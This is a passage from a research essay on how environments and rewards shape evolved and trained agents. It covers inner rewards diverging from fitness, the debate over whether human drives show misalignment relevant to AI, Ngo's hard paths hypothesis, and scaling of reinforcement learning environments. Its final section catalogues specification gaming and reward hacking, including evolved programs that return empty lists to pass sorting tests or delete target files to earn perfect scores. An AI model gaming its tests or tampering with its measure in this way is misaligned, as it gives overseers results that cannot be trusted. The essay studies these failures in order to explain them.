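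Real and sham runs began to differ after two further changes. Genomes could now grow by adding nodes to a network like those behind Picbreeder's images, and new kinds of agent got some protection from established ones. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from four runs of 5,000 generations, and it concerns genome size and the number of species rather than new abilities.

In a later comparison by the project's sole developer, the agents' networks grew to about 467 nodes when the world's physics mutated alongside them, against about 52 under fixed physics. Both populations still did the same thing, which was to secrete, wait and move. The comparison used a single random seed. The most likely explanation for the larger networks is bloat, meaning useless structure that builds up because little removes it, although the extra nodes may do something that the measurements of behaviour missed.

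Bejjani and colleagues' much larger worlds produced new behaviour, but it was still fairly simple after two million steps. Agents fetched food, avoided wasted movement and attacked neighbours. Their small networks had no memory, so it is hard to tell whether the world or the agents limited what evolved.

### Where richer made things worse

| Property | Best evidence that it helps | Where more of it failed or did harm |
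|---|---|---|
| Size | Mining evolves sooner and populations last longer | Without a compass, only one of the four largest worlds mined |
| Senses | A compass makes mining far more likely | Seeing beyond a 7 × 7 patch added nothing |
| Variety | Obstacles led to jumping in five of five searches, not three | Too few searches to be sure |
| Change over time | Higher average fitness; more new functions with switches every 30 generations | Lower peaks for some pairs of targets; fewer new functions with switches every 3 generations |
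| Informative patterns | Trails finished in 54 of 150 runs, against none of 50 | An easy trick often left little reason to learn |
| Adapting standards | 82.1% against 75.0% on programming tasks | No gain for the all-round proof writer |

The clearest failures happened when an environment required something that the population had no way to approach from its current state. Three generations gave selection little time to respond, a random first turn required several abilities at once, and a perfect solution to one pattern left nothing to build on for the next. Adding more of any environmental property can't fix these failures by itself.

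The effect of each property also depends on the other properties and on the agents. On the 256-wide beach, every population with the smallest networks died out, and so did half of those with the largest. On the 512-wide beach, both kinds mined consistently. A researcher who tested only the smaller beach could reasonably have blamed the networks for the extinctions.

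## Inner rewards that differ from fitness

Bejjani and colleagues' agents never learned, so a useful habit could arise only through mutations to the network that controlled them. In agents that learn, a mutation can instead change what the agent finds rewarding, and the agent then learns the habit itself.

Evolving a reward function takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries actions and learns to favor those that bring more inner reward. The outer loop is evolution, which changes the inherited reward function from one generation to the next. In the simplest version, offspring don't inherit what the agent learned.

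Evolution and learning within a lifetime pick up different regularities. Suppose food is always in boxes, but the boxes are in different places for each agent. A liking for opening boxes helps every generation, so it is worth inheriting. Each agent has to learn the route to its nearest box, because that route helps no other agent.

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early system with evolved inner rewards in 1991. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes how each agent inherited the starting connections of two neural networks. The action network chose what to do and changed with experience. The evaluation network guided those changes by scoring how well things were going, and it stayed fixed for life. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms could learn only because they could already recognise the right answer. Ackley and Littman let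 evolution supply that ability. An agent whose evaluation network scores nearby food highly can start learning to approach food before it has ever eaten any. Agents whose network scores predators highly will learn to approach predators, and their lineage will probably die out.

### The optimal reward problem

Which inner reward should selection favour? Singh and colleagues posed this as an optimisation problem in 2009, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later developed it further. For a learner $A$, the best inner reward is

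$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

To evaluate one candidate:

1. Take a reward function $r$ from $R_A$, the set of reward functions that the learner can use.
2. Draw an environment $E$ from the distribution $P$ of environments it might be born into.
3. Let the learner live there, learning from $r$. This produces a life history $h$.
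4. Compute the fitness $F(h)$ of that life.
5. Average over many lives.

The best inner reward is the candidate with the highest average.

The set $R_A$ includes the fitness-based reward, which the agent receives exactly when its fitness goes up. The best inner reward in the set therefore does at least as well as the fitness-based one. A learner with unlimited time and a perfect understanding of its world would gain nothing from any other reward, so any advantage must come from the learner's limits.

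### A bird that looks in the wrong place

In one example, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid where each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm is at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird learns by counting how often each outcome has followed each action in a given situation, and it plans the course of action with the highest expected reward. But it treats what it can observe right now as the whole situation, so it ignores where it has already looked.

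Suppose the bird gets an inner reward of 1 for eating and 0 for everything else, which matches fitness exactly. It wanders at random until it eats its first worm, say in the top corridor. If this was its first visit to that square, it has found a worm there every time. It steps out, goes back in and finds nothing, so its estimate of finding a worm there falls to 1 in 2, then to 1 in 3 after another failure, and so on. The estimate never reaches zero, and the bird has no record of food anywhere else, so it keeps returning to the top corridor, the one place where the new worm can't be.

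Singh and colleagues then added an inner reward for doing things the bird had not done lately. If the bird last took an action in the same situation $c$ steps ago, taking it again gives a reward of $1 - 1/c$. The reward is 0 for an immediate repeat, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred.

| Inner reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Average worms per life |
|---|---|---|---|
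| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The best reward gives neglected actions nearly seven times the weight of eating, although they add nothing to fitness by themselves. The bird still expects worms in the wrong places, but the growing reward for neglected actions sends it around the other corridors. This resembles novelty search, except that the bird is rewarded for novelty during its life and its fitness still depends only on worms. The bird is still far from perfect, eating about once every 24 steps when the shortest trip between the ends of neighbouring corridors takes five moves.

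Engineers often speed up learning by adding "shaping" rewards, which are designed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. These wouldn't help this bird, because under its faulty model the best behaviour is to stay stuck. It needs an inner reward that permanently changes what it aims for.

Inner rewards can also lead agents to learn a behaviour before it improves their fitness. In another experiment, agents had to open a box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Agents with a fitness-based reward could start learning that boxes lead to food only once the food arrived. The best inner reward also favoured opening boxes, so agents practised this before there was any food and could eat as soon as it appeared. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't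 stop to eat enough.

None of these rewards evolved. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions directly in the box experiment, so their results show which inner rewards selection would favour, but not whether it would find them. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, inner rewards did evolve through births and deaths alone, but only two numbers had to evolve.

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the economists Rayo and Robson (2012) explain inner rewards as a way to combine information from evolution with information that only the animal can get. An inner reward for food, for example, reflects a long history of selection establishing that food is good for the animal, while the animal itself has to find out where the food is.

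### When the world changes

An inner reward that suits one set of environments may be harmful in another. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested whether a population could revise its rewards quickly enough to survive a change of environment. The simulation contains creatures called Ents, which eat, mate and die. They get inner rewards for things such as eating, reproducing and picking up coins. All the Ents share one neural network, which trains continuously on their combined experience, so learned behaviour persists after an individual Ent dies.

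Each Ent keeps the same reward values for life, but a mother passes on revised ones:

1. At each birth, she compares the reward of each kind that she has collected so far with the amount she inherited as the expectation for her age.
2. If she has collected more, her offspring get a slightly higher value for that reward, along with a higher expectation.
3. If she has collected less, they get lower ones.

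Only the penalty for pain stays fixed. The rule doesn't depend on whether an activity benefited the mother, so a mother who gathered many coins passes on a stronger liking for coins even if gathering them wasted her time. But Ents that waste their time tend to have fewer offspring, so selection removes the bad revisions.

Coins were useless in the main test, although each one initially gave an inner reward of 0.3. Their supply rose from 10 every ten seconds to more than 100. In earlier runs, Ents with fixed behaviour and fixed rewards always died out when the supply was 50 or more every ten seconds, because they spent too much time collecting coins.

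| What could change | Populations that survived, slower rise in coins | Populations that survived, faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only bodies | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Learned behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and inner rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| All three | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning alone only delayed the collapse, from about 6,200 seconds to about 10,000 with the slower rise. The Ents were learning to pursue a reward that was killing them. In the populations that survived, the value of a coin fell to about 0.03 or 0.04.

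When Bailey made the coins nourishing, their value rose to the maximum of 1 and the value of ordinary food fell. When the coins were mildly poisonous and their supply rose slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived. When the poison was stronger and the supply rose faster, none of 12 survived. Bailey's explanation is that mutations to the body did some harm, which under the faster rise destroyed populations before their rewards could adapt.

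The method can only adjust rewards that are already on the list. Ents that started with almost no reward for coins came to value nourishing coins, but the list already had an entry for coins. The experiment had no condition where reward values mutated at random, so it can't separate the effect of the mothers' experience from that of ordinary selection on inherited rewards.

### A target that the other agents move

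Bailey changed the Ents' world from outside, but in most ecosystems the inhabitants also change it themselves. Abrantes and colleagues call a reward function aligned when maximising it also maximises fitness. Selection slowly moves inner rewards toward alignment, but as other agents evolve, different behaviour becomes fit, and the gap between reward and fitness can widen again. The best reward function for a lone learner in a static world is fixed, but among other learners it depends on what the others are currently doing, so evolution may have no fixed reward function to settle on.

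They argue for this without measuring it, and their experiments avoid the problem by using a reward that no animal could have. At every step, an agent's reward is the sum, over all living agents, of the fraction of its genes that each one carries. If each agent has 32 genes, it gets 1 for itself and 0.5 for a relative that shares 16 of them. When it dies, it gets a final reward for the copies of its genes that live on.

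The reward stayed the same, but the behaviour that earned it kept changing. In a world of five families, agents first learned to attack everyone they met. As the families grew, agents met relatives more often, and violence within families shortened lives until the agents learned to spare their kin. Later, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives eat them. An inherited liking for fighting would have helped agents in the first period but harmed them once most of the agents they met were relatives.

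Alignment alone doesn't make a reward easy to learn from. The bird's reward for worms was perfectly aligned with its fitness, but the bird ate only about one worm in its life. Abrantes and colleagues' reward is given at every step, so a learner gets far more feedback.

### Do human drives show misalignment?

Whether humans are an example of this gap between inner rewards and fitness matters in a dispute about AI. If selection for offspring produced people who want other things, training an AI on some measure might also produce a system with a different goal.

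Those who accept the analogy point out that ancestors who enjoyed sex and food tended to leave more descendants. Contraception then separated sex from having children, and people still enjoyed sex. Sperm donation supports their case even better. Anyone who understands evolution can work out that a man could father hundreds of children this way with very little effort or expense, but hardly anyone tries. Understanding what selection favours evidently doesn't make people want it. Broad drives such as curiosity or the fear of death make the worry worse because they don't specify any particular behaviour. When circumstances change, people can reason from these drives to actions that no ancestor took.

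One reply is that selection favoured particular traits and never shaped anyone to pursue fitness, which only measures how strongly those traits were favoured. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths left more offspring than light ones, and when the air cleared, the advantage reversed. The favoured moths had higher fitness in both cases, although their colours were opposite. In the same way, selection favoured people who wanted sex, cared for their children and wanted many other things. People still have these drives, and most still have children or want them. On this view, human drives have survived an enormous change in conditions rather well, and an AI trained consistently toward one goal might retain it even better.

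This is a fair description of selection, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides can agree that the drives persisted and that their effect on the number of offspring changed. They disagree about whether the drives or that effect correspond to what a developer wants from an AI. The drives' persistence is reassuring if the developer wants the drive itself, but the human case is a warning if the drive was only a means to some result. The optimal reward problem raises the same issue, because the best inner reward depends on the distribution of environments and may not produce high fitness when that distribution changes.

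Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy between evolution and AI training. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities improve suddenly and its alignment fails to keep up.) Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one update per generation and never corrects what a brain is learning. AI developers train a model directly and can intervene during training. Pope also argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, because every brain starts learning afresh in the world it is born into. We therefore can't use the differences between them to predict how an already trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

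That is a strong objection to using contraception to forecast what a finished AI will do after its release. A narrower problem remains, because the same inner reward can lead to very different results when a learner grows up in a different environment. Anyone who writes a reward function for one environment and reuses it in another faces this problem.

The objection about training also depends on how developers build the system. Pope considers it wasteful to put far more resources into an inner loop than into the outer one, and ordinary training doesn't do this. But Habitats has two loops, because it evolves reward functions and trains a policy on each. Such a system is more like human evolution than ordinary training is, and how much more depends on how much learning happens between rounds of selection.

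## Whether general intelligence depends on the training environment

Developers train most AI systems by gradient descent rather than evolution. This method works out how a small change to each weight in a network would affect its score, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. The landscape now consists of possible settings of the weights instead of possible genomes, but the environment still determines its heights. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, asked how much the choice of environment matters if the aim is general intelligence.

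Ngo later explained to Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that by general intelligence he means whatever lets people do well at a wide range of tasks. He admits that this is imprecise. A system that does one thing can memorise rules of thumb, but one that faces many environments, long projects or very little data has to learn more from less information.

### Easy paths and hard paths

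Ngo separates two questions about any training environment:

1. How much better do generally intelligent systems score there than other systems?
2. How easily can training get to one? This depends on whether the local slopes usually lead toward general intelligence, and on how hard it is to escape from the places where training gets stuck.

General intelligence could be by far the best solution in an environment and still be almost impossible to reach.

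The *easy paths hypothesis* is that in many environments general intelligence scores far better than the alternatives and training can easily reach it. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare, even among large collections of separate tasks. If so, most training will produce narrow skills unless the environment has particular features, and nobody knows for certain which ones.

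Ngo's case for taking hard paths seriously has four premises:

1. Training improves what it scores, and it can only score particular tasks. Large networks are so good at fitting their feedback that they can memorise random answers.
2. People once expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence. The systems that mastered them were useless at anything else.
3. Human evolution proves that at least one environment produces general intelligence, but not that such environments are common. Anyone who asks the question must have evolved in one where it worked.
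4. Our ancestors lived under an unusual combination of conditions, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, dexterous fingers and a voice capable of speech. Several of these may have been necessary.

Ngo tests the intuition behind the last premise by imagining that another species is given as many neurons as a human has, without added weight or energy use, and that only its brain evolves for a hundred million years. He expects that most species would become cleverer at what they already do and never discover a scientific law. This is a guess, and he notes that it is biased for our close relatives because their history overlaps with ours. The games are better evidence, although they are a small sample of environments with fixed rules and one way to win.

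Unlike evolution, researchers can also design an environment to produce general intelligence. Ngo accepted this but expected some useful features to be difficult to build, such as a simulation that allows very flexible tool use. He concluded only that hard paths to general AI were plausible enough that it would probably arrive later than one would otherwise expect.

### Objections about computing power and algorithms

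One critic replied that AI was held back by a lack of computing power, not a lack of good environments. Nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good Go simulator, and GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had not used all its training text even once. Ngo answered that progress on existing environments is little evidence of what better ones would achieve. He asked whether researchers with algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the computing power would know what to train on. He conceded that his claim was much weaker as a description of 2020 than as a forecast for later decades.

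Another critic thought that GPT-3's training environment was good enough but its architecture was wrong, and that a learning algorithm better suited to reasoning might become generally intelligent on the same text. Ngo allowed that a more powerful learner could succeed, but he doubted that researchers would create one by building reasoning into the design. GPT-3 was very good at text but arguably couldn't reason, and he considered this weaker evidence of the same kind as the chess programs.

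The same critic's stronger point was that language is hard to evolve, because speakers' ability to put meaning into sounds and listeners' ability to get it out are each of little use without the other. An AI trained on human text does not face this problem. Ngo agreed and revised his argument, and he also accepted that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

### A simple reward in a rich world

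Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, took a much more optimistic view of environments. Their hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". (This differs from the older reward hypothesis, that rewards can express every goal, for which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the necessary conditions.)

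Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually invent machinery or found a company. The difficulty comes entirely from the environment, since the reward itself is trivial. They therefore expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, and they don't think the emergence of some kind of intelligence depends on the details of the environment, provided it is rich.

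They also point to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of each game. Its openings, tactics and sense of territory all developed from that one signal. AlphaZero plays against itself, so even a game between two terrible players produces a winner and a loser to learn from. The reward therefore isn't sparse in the way that stalls evolution.

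The pebble argument mainly answers Ngo's first question, since it describes what the highest-scoring agent would be able to do. An agent that picks up the pebbles at its feet also earns reward, and training may never get it any further, much as many of Avida's trail-following organisms never got beyond a fixed habit. On the second question, Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful learners in complex environments will succeed in practice. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

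TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". This criticism has some merit, because whenever an agent fails to become intelligent, a defender can reply that its world was too simple or its learning algorithm too weak. *Reward is not enough* (2022) objects that reward maximisation has worked only in a limited class of applications and doesn't explain intelligence more widely.

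TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* makes a more practical criticism. It accepts that natural selection shows the idea is sound in principle, but argues that rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of computing power, and that starting later to save time would mean reconstructing millions of interdependent species. Every shortcut also builds in the designer's prior knowledge, even one as basic as giving a robot arms and cameras.

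In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to using a single number as the reward. Evolution may optimise only reproductive fitness, but the animals it produces balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, none of which always takes priority. Combining such goals in a weighted sum can also rule out sensible compromises. Suppose one behaviour scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for food and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extremes always gets at least 5, while the compromise gets 4. This is a problem with weighted sums more than with single numbers, since rewarding the smaller of the two scores would favour the compromise. Vamplew and colleagues' better argument is that an agent that has only ever seen one total has little information to use when the goal changes, whereas an agent that tracks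 each component can adapt almost at once.

### Text first, then rewards

AI developers have since settled on a method that neither side described. They first train a model to predict a huge amount of human text. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, which trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The tasks now include simulated spreadsheets, shopping sites and office software.

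If Ngo was right about narrow training, training on one task should produce narrow improvement, and training on more kinds of task should produce broader improvement. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLVE* with 400 small environments. Each environment is a program that generates unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments and tested them on 50 that none had seen. Every model did better when trained on more environments. Since one environment could already supply unlimited data, the improvement came from variety.

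Zeng and colleagues then took a small model that had stopped improving with further training on about 136,000 ordinary problems. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the old problems raised it by 0.49 points, using more than three times as much computing power. The gain from the environments is modest, but they were designed as exercises, not to resemble the tests. Of the language-model results here, this one is closest to the evolutionary claim that rewards for one activity can build parts that another can use.

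Other results agree. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from zero to 1,978 raised the average score on four tool-use tests from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, but its last step added 10 environments and the one before added 25, so one would expect a smaller gain even without diminishing returns.

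According to *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a robot model trained on a single task got better at that task but often worse at handling unfamiliar objects. When trained on more tasks with the right algorithm, it improved on tasks outside its training by up to 58 percentage points if only the scene was new, and by up to 39 if the object was new too.

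If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts before reinforcement learning, it can already solve it in a sense, and the training may only make it more reliable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes evidence that the changes are concentrated in a few decisions, and that for one model a short opening cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that better individual steps can add up to reasoning the model didn't have before. This is plausible, and at some point the distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one matters little. If a solution takes ten steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole chain works about once in a thousand attempts, but at 95% per step it works about 60% of the time.

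### Which hypothesis has done better

The hard paths hypothesis has done badly as a forecast of difficulty. Training on a single source of data, human text, took models much further toward generality than Ngo expected in 2020, and models first trained on it now write software, do mathematics and handle office work. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. When asked what could still prevent superintelligence by 2036, he named a failure to generalise beyond what people put into an environment, which he thought unlikely.

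The hard paths hypothesis remains plausible as a claim about how common good environments are. Text is a very unusual environment because generally intelligent beings wrote it, so its success is little evidence of what would happen in an environment chosen at random, or in one without any trace of human thought. The results on single tasks also look much as we would expect from Ngo's first premise. Developers found a good path partly because they could use text produced by humans, who had become intelligent by an earlier path.

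His reply about computing power has also held up well. Barber and Denain call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck, and report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. But the critic had a point about the money, since OpenAI's projected computing bill for research and development in 2026 is about $19 billion. Reasoning didn't require a new architecture either, since models of the same basic type as GPT-3 learned to reason much better once developers rewarded correct answers.

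"Reward is enough" is harder to judge because nobody has tested its claim, which is about a single reward in one complex world. Developers instead train models in thousands of small, separately graded environments, and only after the models have learned a great deal from people. Silver and colleagues did predict that learning from existing data would be limited to problems largely solved in that data, and the move to reinforcement learning is consistent with that prediction. But reward alone has not produced anything as general as a language model.

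Two of its authors, David Silver and Richard Sutton, are still trying to build general intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sutton has co-founded a laboratory to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence.

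### What carries over from evolution

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a simple kind of evolution is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added when mutations are very small. This kind of evolution mutates a network's weights at random and uses the score to decide which changes to keep. The proof doesn't cover large changes, such as a mutation in Avida that switches on a whole function, or competition within a population.

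Both methods follow present differences in score, so both stall when there are none. Common algorithms for training language models compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare. With a success rate of $p$ and $n$ attempts, the chance of getting a usable mixture is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, that chance is about 1 in 16,000. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want tasks that the model already solves 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. This is the argument about sparse reward again, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also concludes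 that when none of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, it needs some outside structure before it can learn from reward.

Zeng and colleagues started every environment at its easiest level and raised the difficulty whenever the model got 90% right. Models trained this way beat models trained on a fixed range of difficulty, even though the fixed range included every level the adaptive training reached.

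Neither evolution nor network training protects an ability that nothing currently rewards. Mutations gradually degrade it in a population. In a network, updates for one task can overwrite what another task needs, as happened to the robots trained on a single task.

Evolution and gradient descent differ most in how they find a direction for change. Mutations are random, and in a network with a billion weights, a random change typically has only about 1/30,000 of its length in the direction that helps most. A gradient gives that direction for all the weights at once. During pretraining, the model also gets a score for every word it predicts, which is far more feedback than evolution gets from the number of offspring. So the number of generations evolution needed to produce something is a poor guide to how long training will take.

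The starting points differ just as much. Avida's ancestor could only copy itself, whereas a pretrained model may solve a hard problem once in fifty attempts before it receives any reward, which is enough for it to start learning from reward.

Evolution still has the advantage of working with a population, while ordinary training adjusts a single model. Separate Avida populations took very different routes to EQU, and the effect of parasites seems to have depended on old and new types living side by side. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's attempts more alike, so it may lose rare solutions that the original model could occasionally find.

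## Telling an unexpected solution from specification gaming

Evolution and gradient descent both favour whatever scores highest, which may be very different from what the designer had in mind. An *unexpected strategy* is any evolved solution that the designer did not foresee, whether or not it serves the designer's purpose. *Specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated measure without achieving what the designer intended the measure to capture.

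*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each from systems that learned instead of evolving. Researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which was specification gaming because it raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move astonished experts and turned out to be pivotal. That move was an unexpected solution because it helped AlphaGo win, as its designers wanted.

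Only the designer's purpose separates specification gaming from an unexpected solution. Surprise can't be the test, because a designer who has heard about the Lego block may expect the same trick next time, and it will still be gaming. Selection doesn't separate the two either, because the program contains the score but not the purpose. If a flipped block and a stacked block earn the same score, the controllers that produced them get the same number of offspring.

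Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, and say there is no objective way to distinguish them. We can distinguish them more exactly if somebody writes down the purpose of the task.

### Hackable proxies

Suppose the purpose is itself a reward function, the "true" reward, and the measure that the researcher actually uses is a proxy for it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the pair hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

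$$J_{proxy}(\pi) < J_{proxy}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{true}(\pi) > J_{true}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the total reward that a policy can expect. Changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. ("Reward hacking" is the common name for specification gaming among people who train agents with rewards.)

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms.

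| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Robot's reward for each | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone earns 1 and is worth 1; the other two rooms earn 0 and are worth 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | One room never earns more than two |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom earn 2 and are worth 2.5; the kitchen earns 1 and is worth 3 |

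So a proxy can leave out the kitchen, or the differences between rooms, and still be safe, as long as what it leaves out never outweighs what it includes. This is easy to get wrong, since the last two rows differ only in the true value of the kitchen.

Even the proxy that leaves out the kitchen stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, earns 1 a day, and its work is worth 1. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten earns an average of 0.9 a day, but its work is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is available, including random ones, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help.

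For a finite set of policies, there is always a harmless proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies. Digital evolution often meets this condition, since there are only finitely many programs up to a given length. But the theorem only shows that a harmless proxy exists, so it doesn't help a researcher whose own proxy is harmful.

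The definition is very strict. A robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would do a great deal of good and score badly on a dishwashing reward, and the existence of such a policy is enough to make the reward hackable. As Skalse and colleagues say, nobody expects a robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward is therefore one that could go wrong, though it may work well in practice.

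Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. For evolution, a natural version of this test is whether the winner is worse than what the researcher started with.

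Both definitions depend on a true reward, which researchers who run evolution experiments rarely write down. In the cases below, we have to infer it from what they said they wanted and how they reacted to the results.

### Gaming the measure

Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of surprises from people working with digital evolution. One of the oldest comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved both the bodies and the controllers of virtual creatures made of blocks. He wanted them to travel across land and measured their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement, so that it gained nothing from starting tall.

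Sims's measure rewarded both walking and falling, but selection probably found falling because it was far fewer mutations away from a random starting creature. Walking takes limbs and a controller that coordinates them, whereas falling takes little more than height.

Peter Krcah, at Charles University in Prague, wanted to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced tall towers that scored well while standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest, so that a motionless tower would score nothing.

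Some scores then improved almost tenfold. When Krcah watched these creatures, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot high into the air as it turned over, without ever jumping. The new measure no longer rewarded standing tall, but it did reward being tall and falling over.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. They wanted a program that sorts, but the evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it has no numbers out of order.

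This case is gaming even by the less strict standard. The faulty program sorted some lists correctly and the "repaired" one sorted none, so the winner was worse than the starting point. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Lehman and colleagues attribute such gaps to people writing tests with human programmers in mind, and a human asked to fix a sorting program is unlikely to submit one that discards the numbers.

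In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One program deleted the files. With the files missing, the test gave that program and all its peers perfect scores. This is close to what Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering, where a system changes the measure instead of satisfying it. Deleting the files also removed the selection pressure, since every candidate now got the same score.

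Sometimes the specification omits a condition that an expert would never think to mention. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses that performed twice as well as two designs thought likely to be the best possible. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

### Exploiting a fault in the world

A sensible measure can also reward the wrong thing if the simulator it's used in is faulty. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitability in the same way as hackability, but keeps the reward fixed and varies the rules for what happens after each action. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality.

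Sims ran into this when he evolved swimmers. He wanted realistic swimming and selected for speed through the water, which would be a good measure in a real pool. His simulator moved time forward in small steps and treated forces as constant during each one. That was accurate enough for ordinary movement, but errors built up when something moved fast. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors added energy that drove them at impossible speeds. His jumpers benefited from a different bug, which threw a creature into the air if two corners of its body touched in a certain way.

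Nick Cheney and colleagues wanted to evolve soft robots that could move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator took larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots with only a few cells evolved. Their lowest cells sank into the floor between one step and the next, the simulator pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate along at a good speed. The fault was in a shortcut that depended on the robot's body, so selection could make the fault worse by changing the body.

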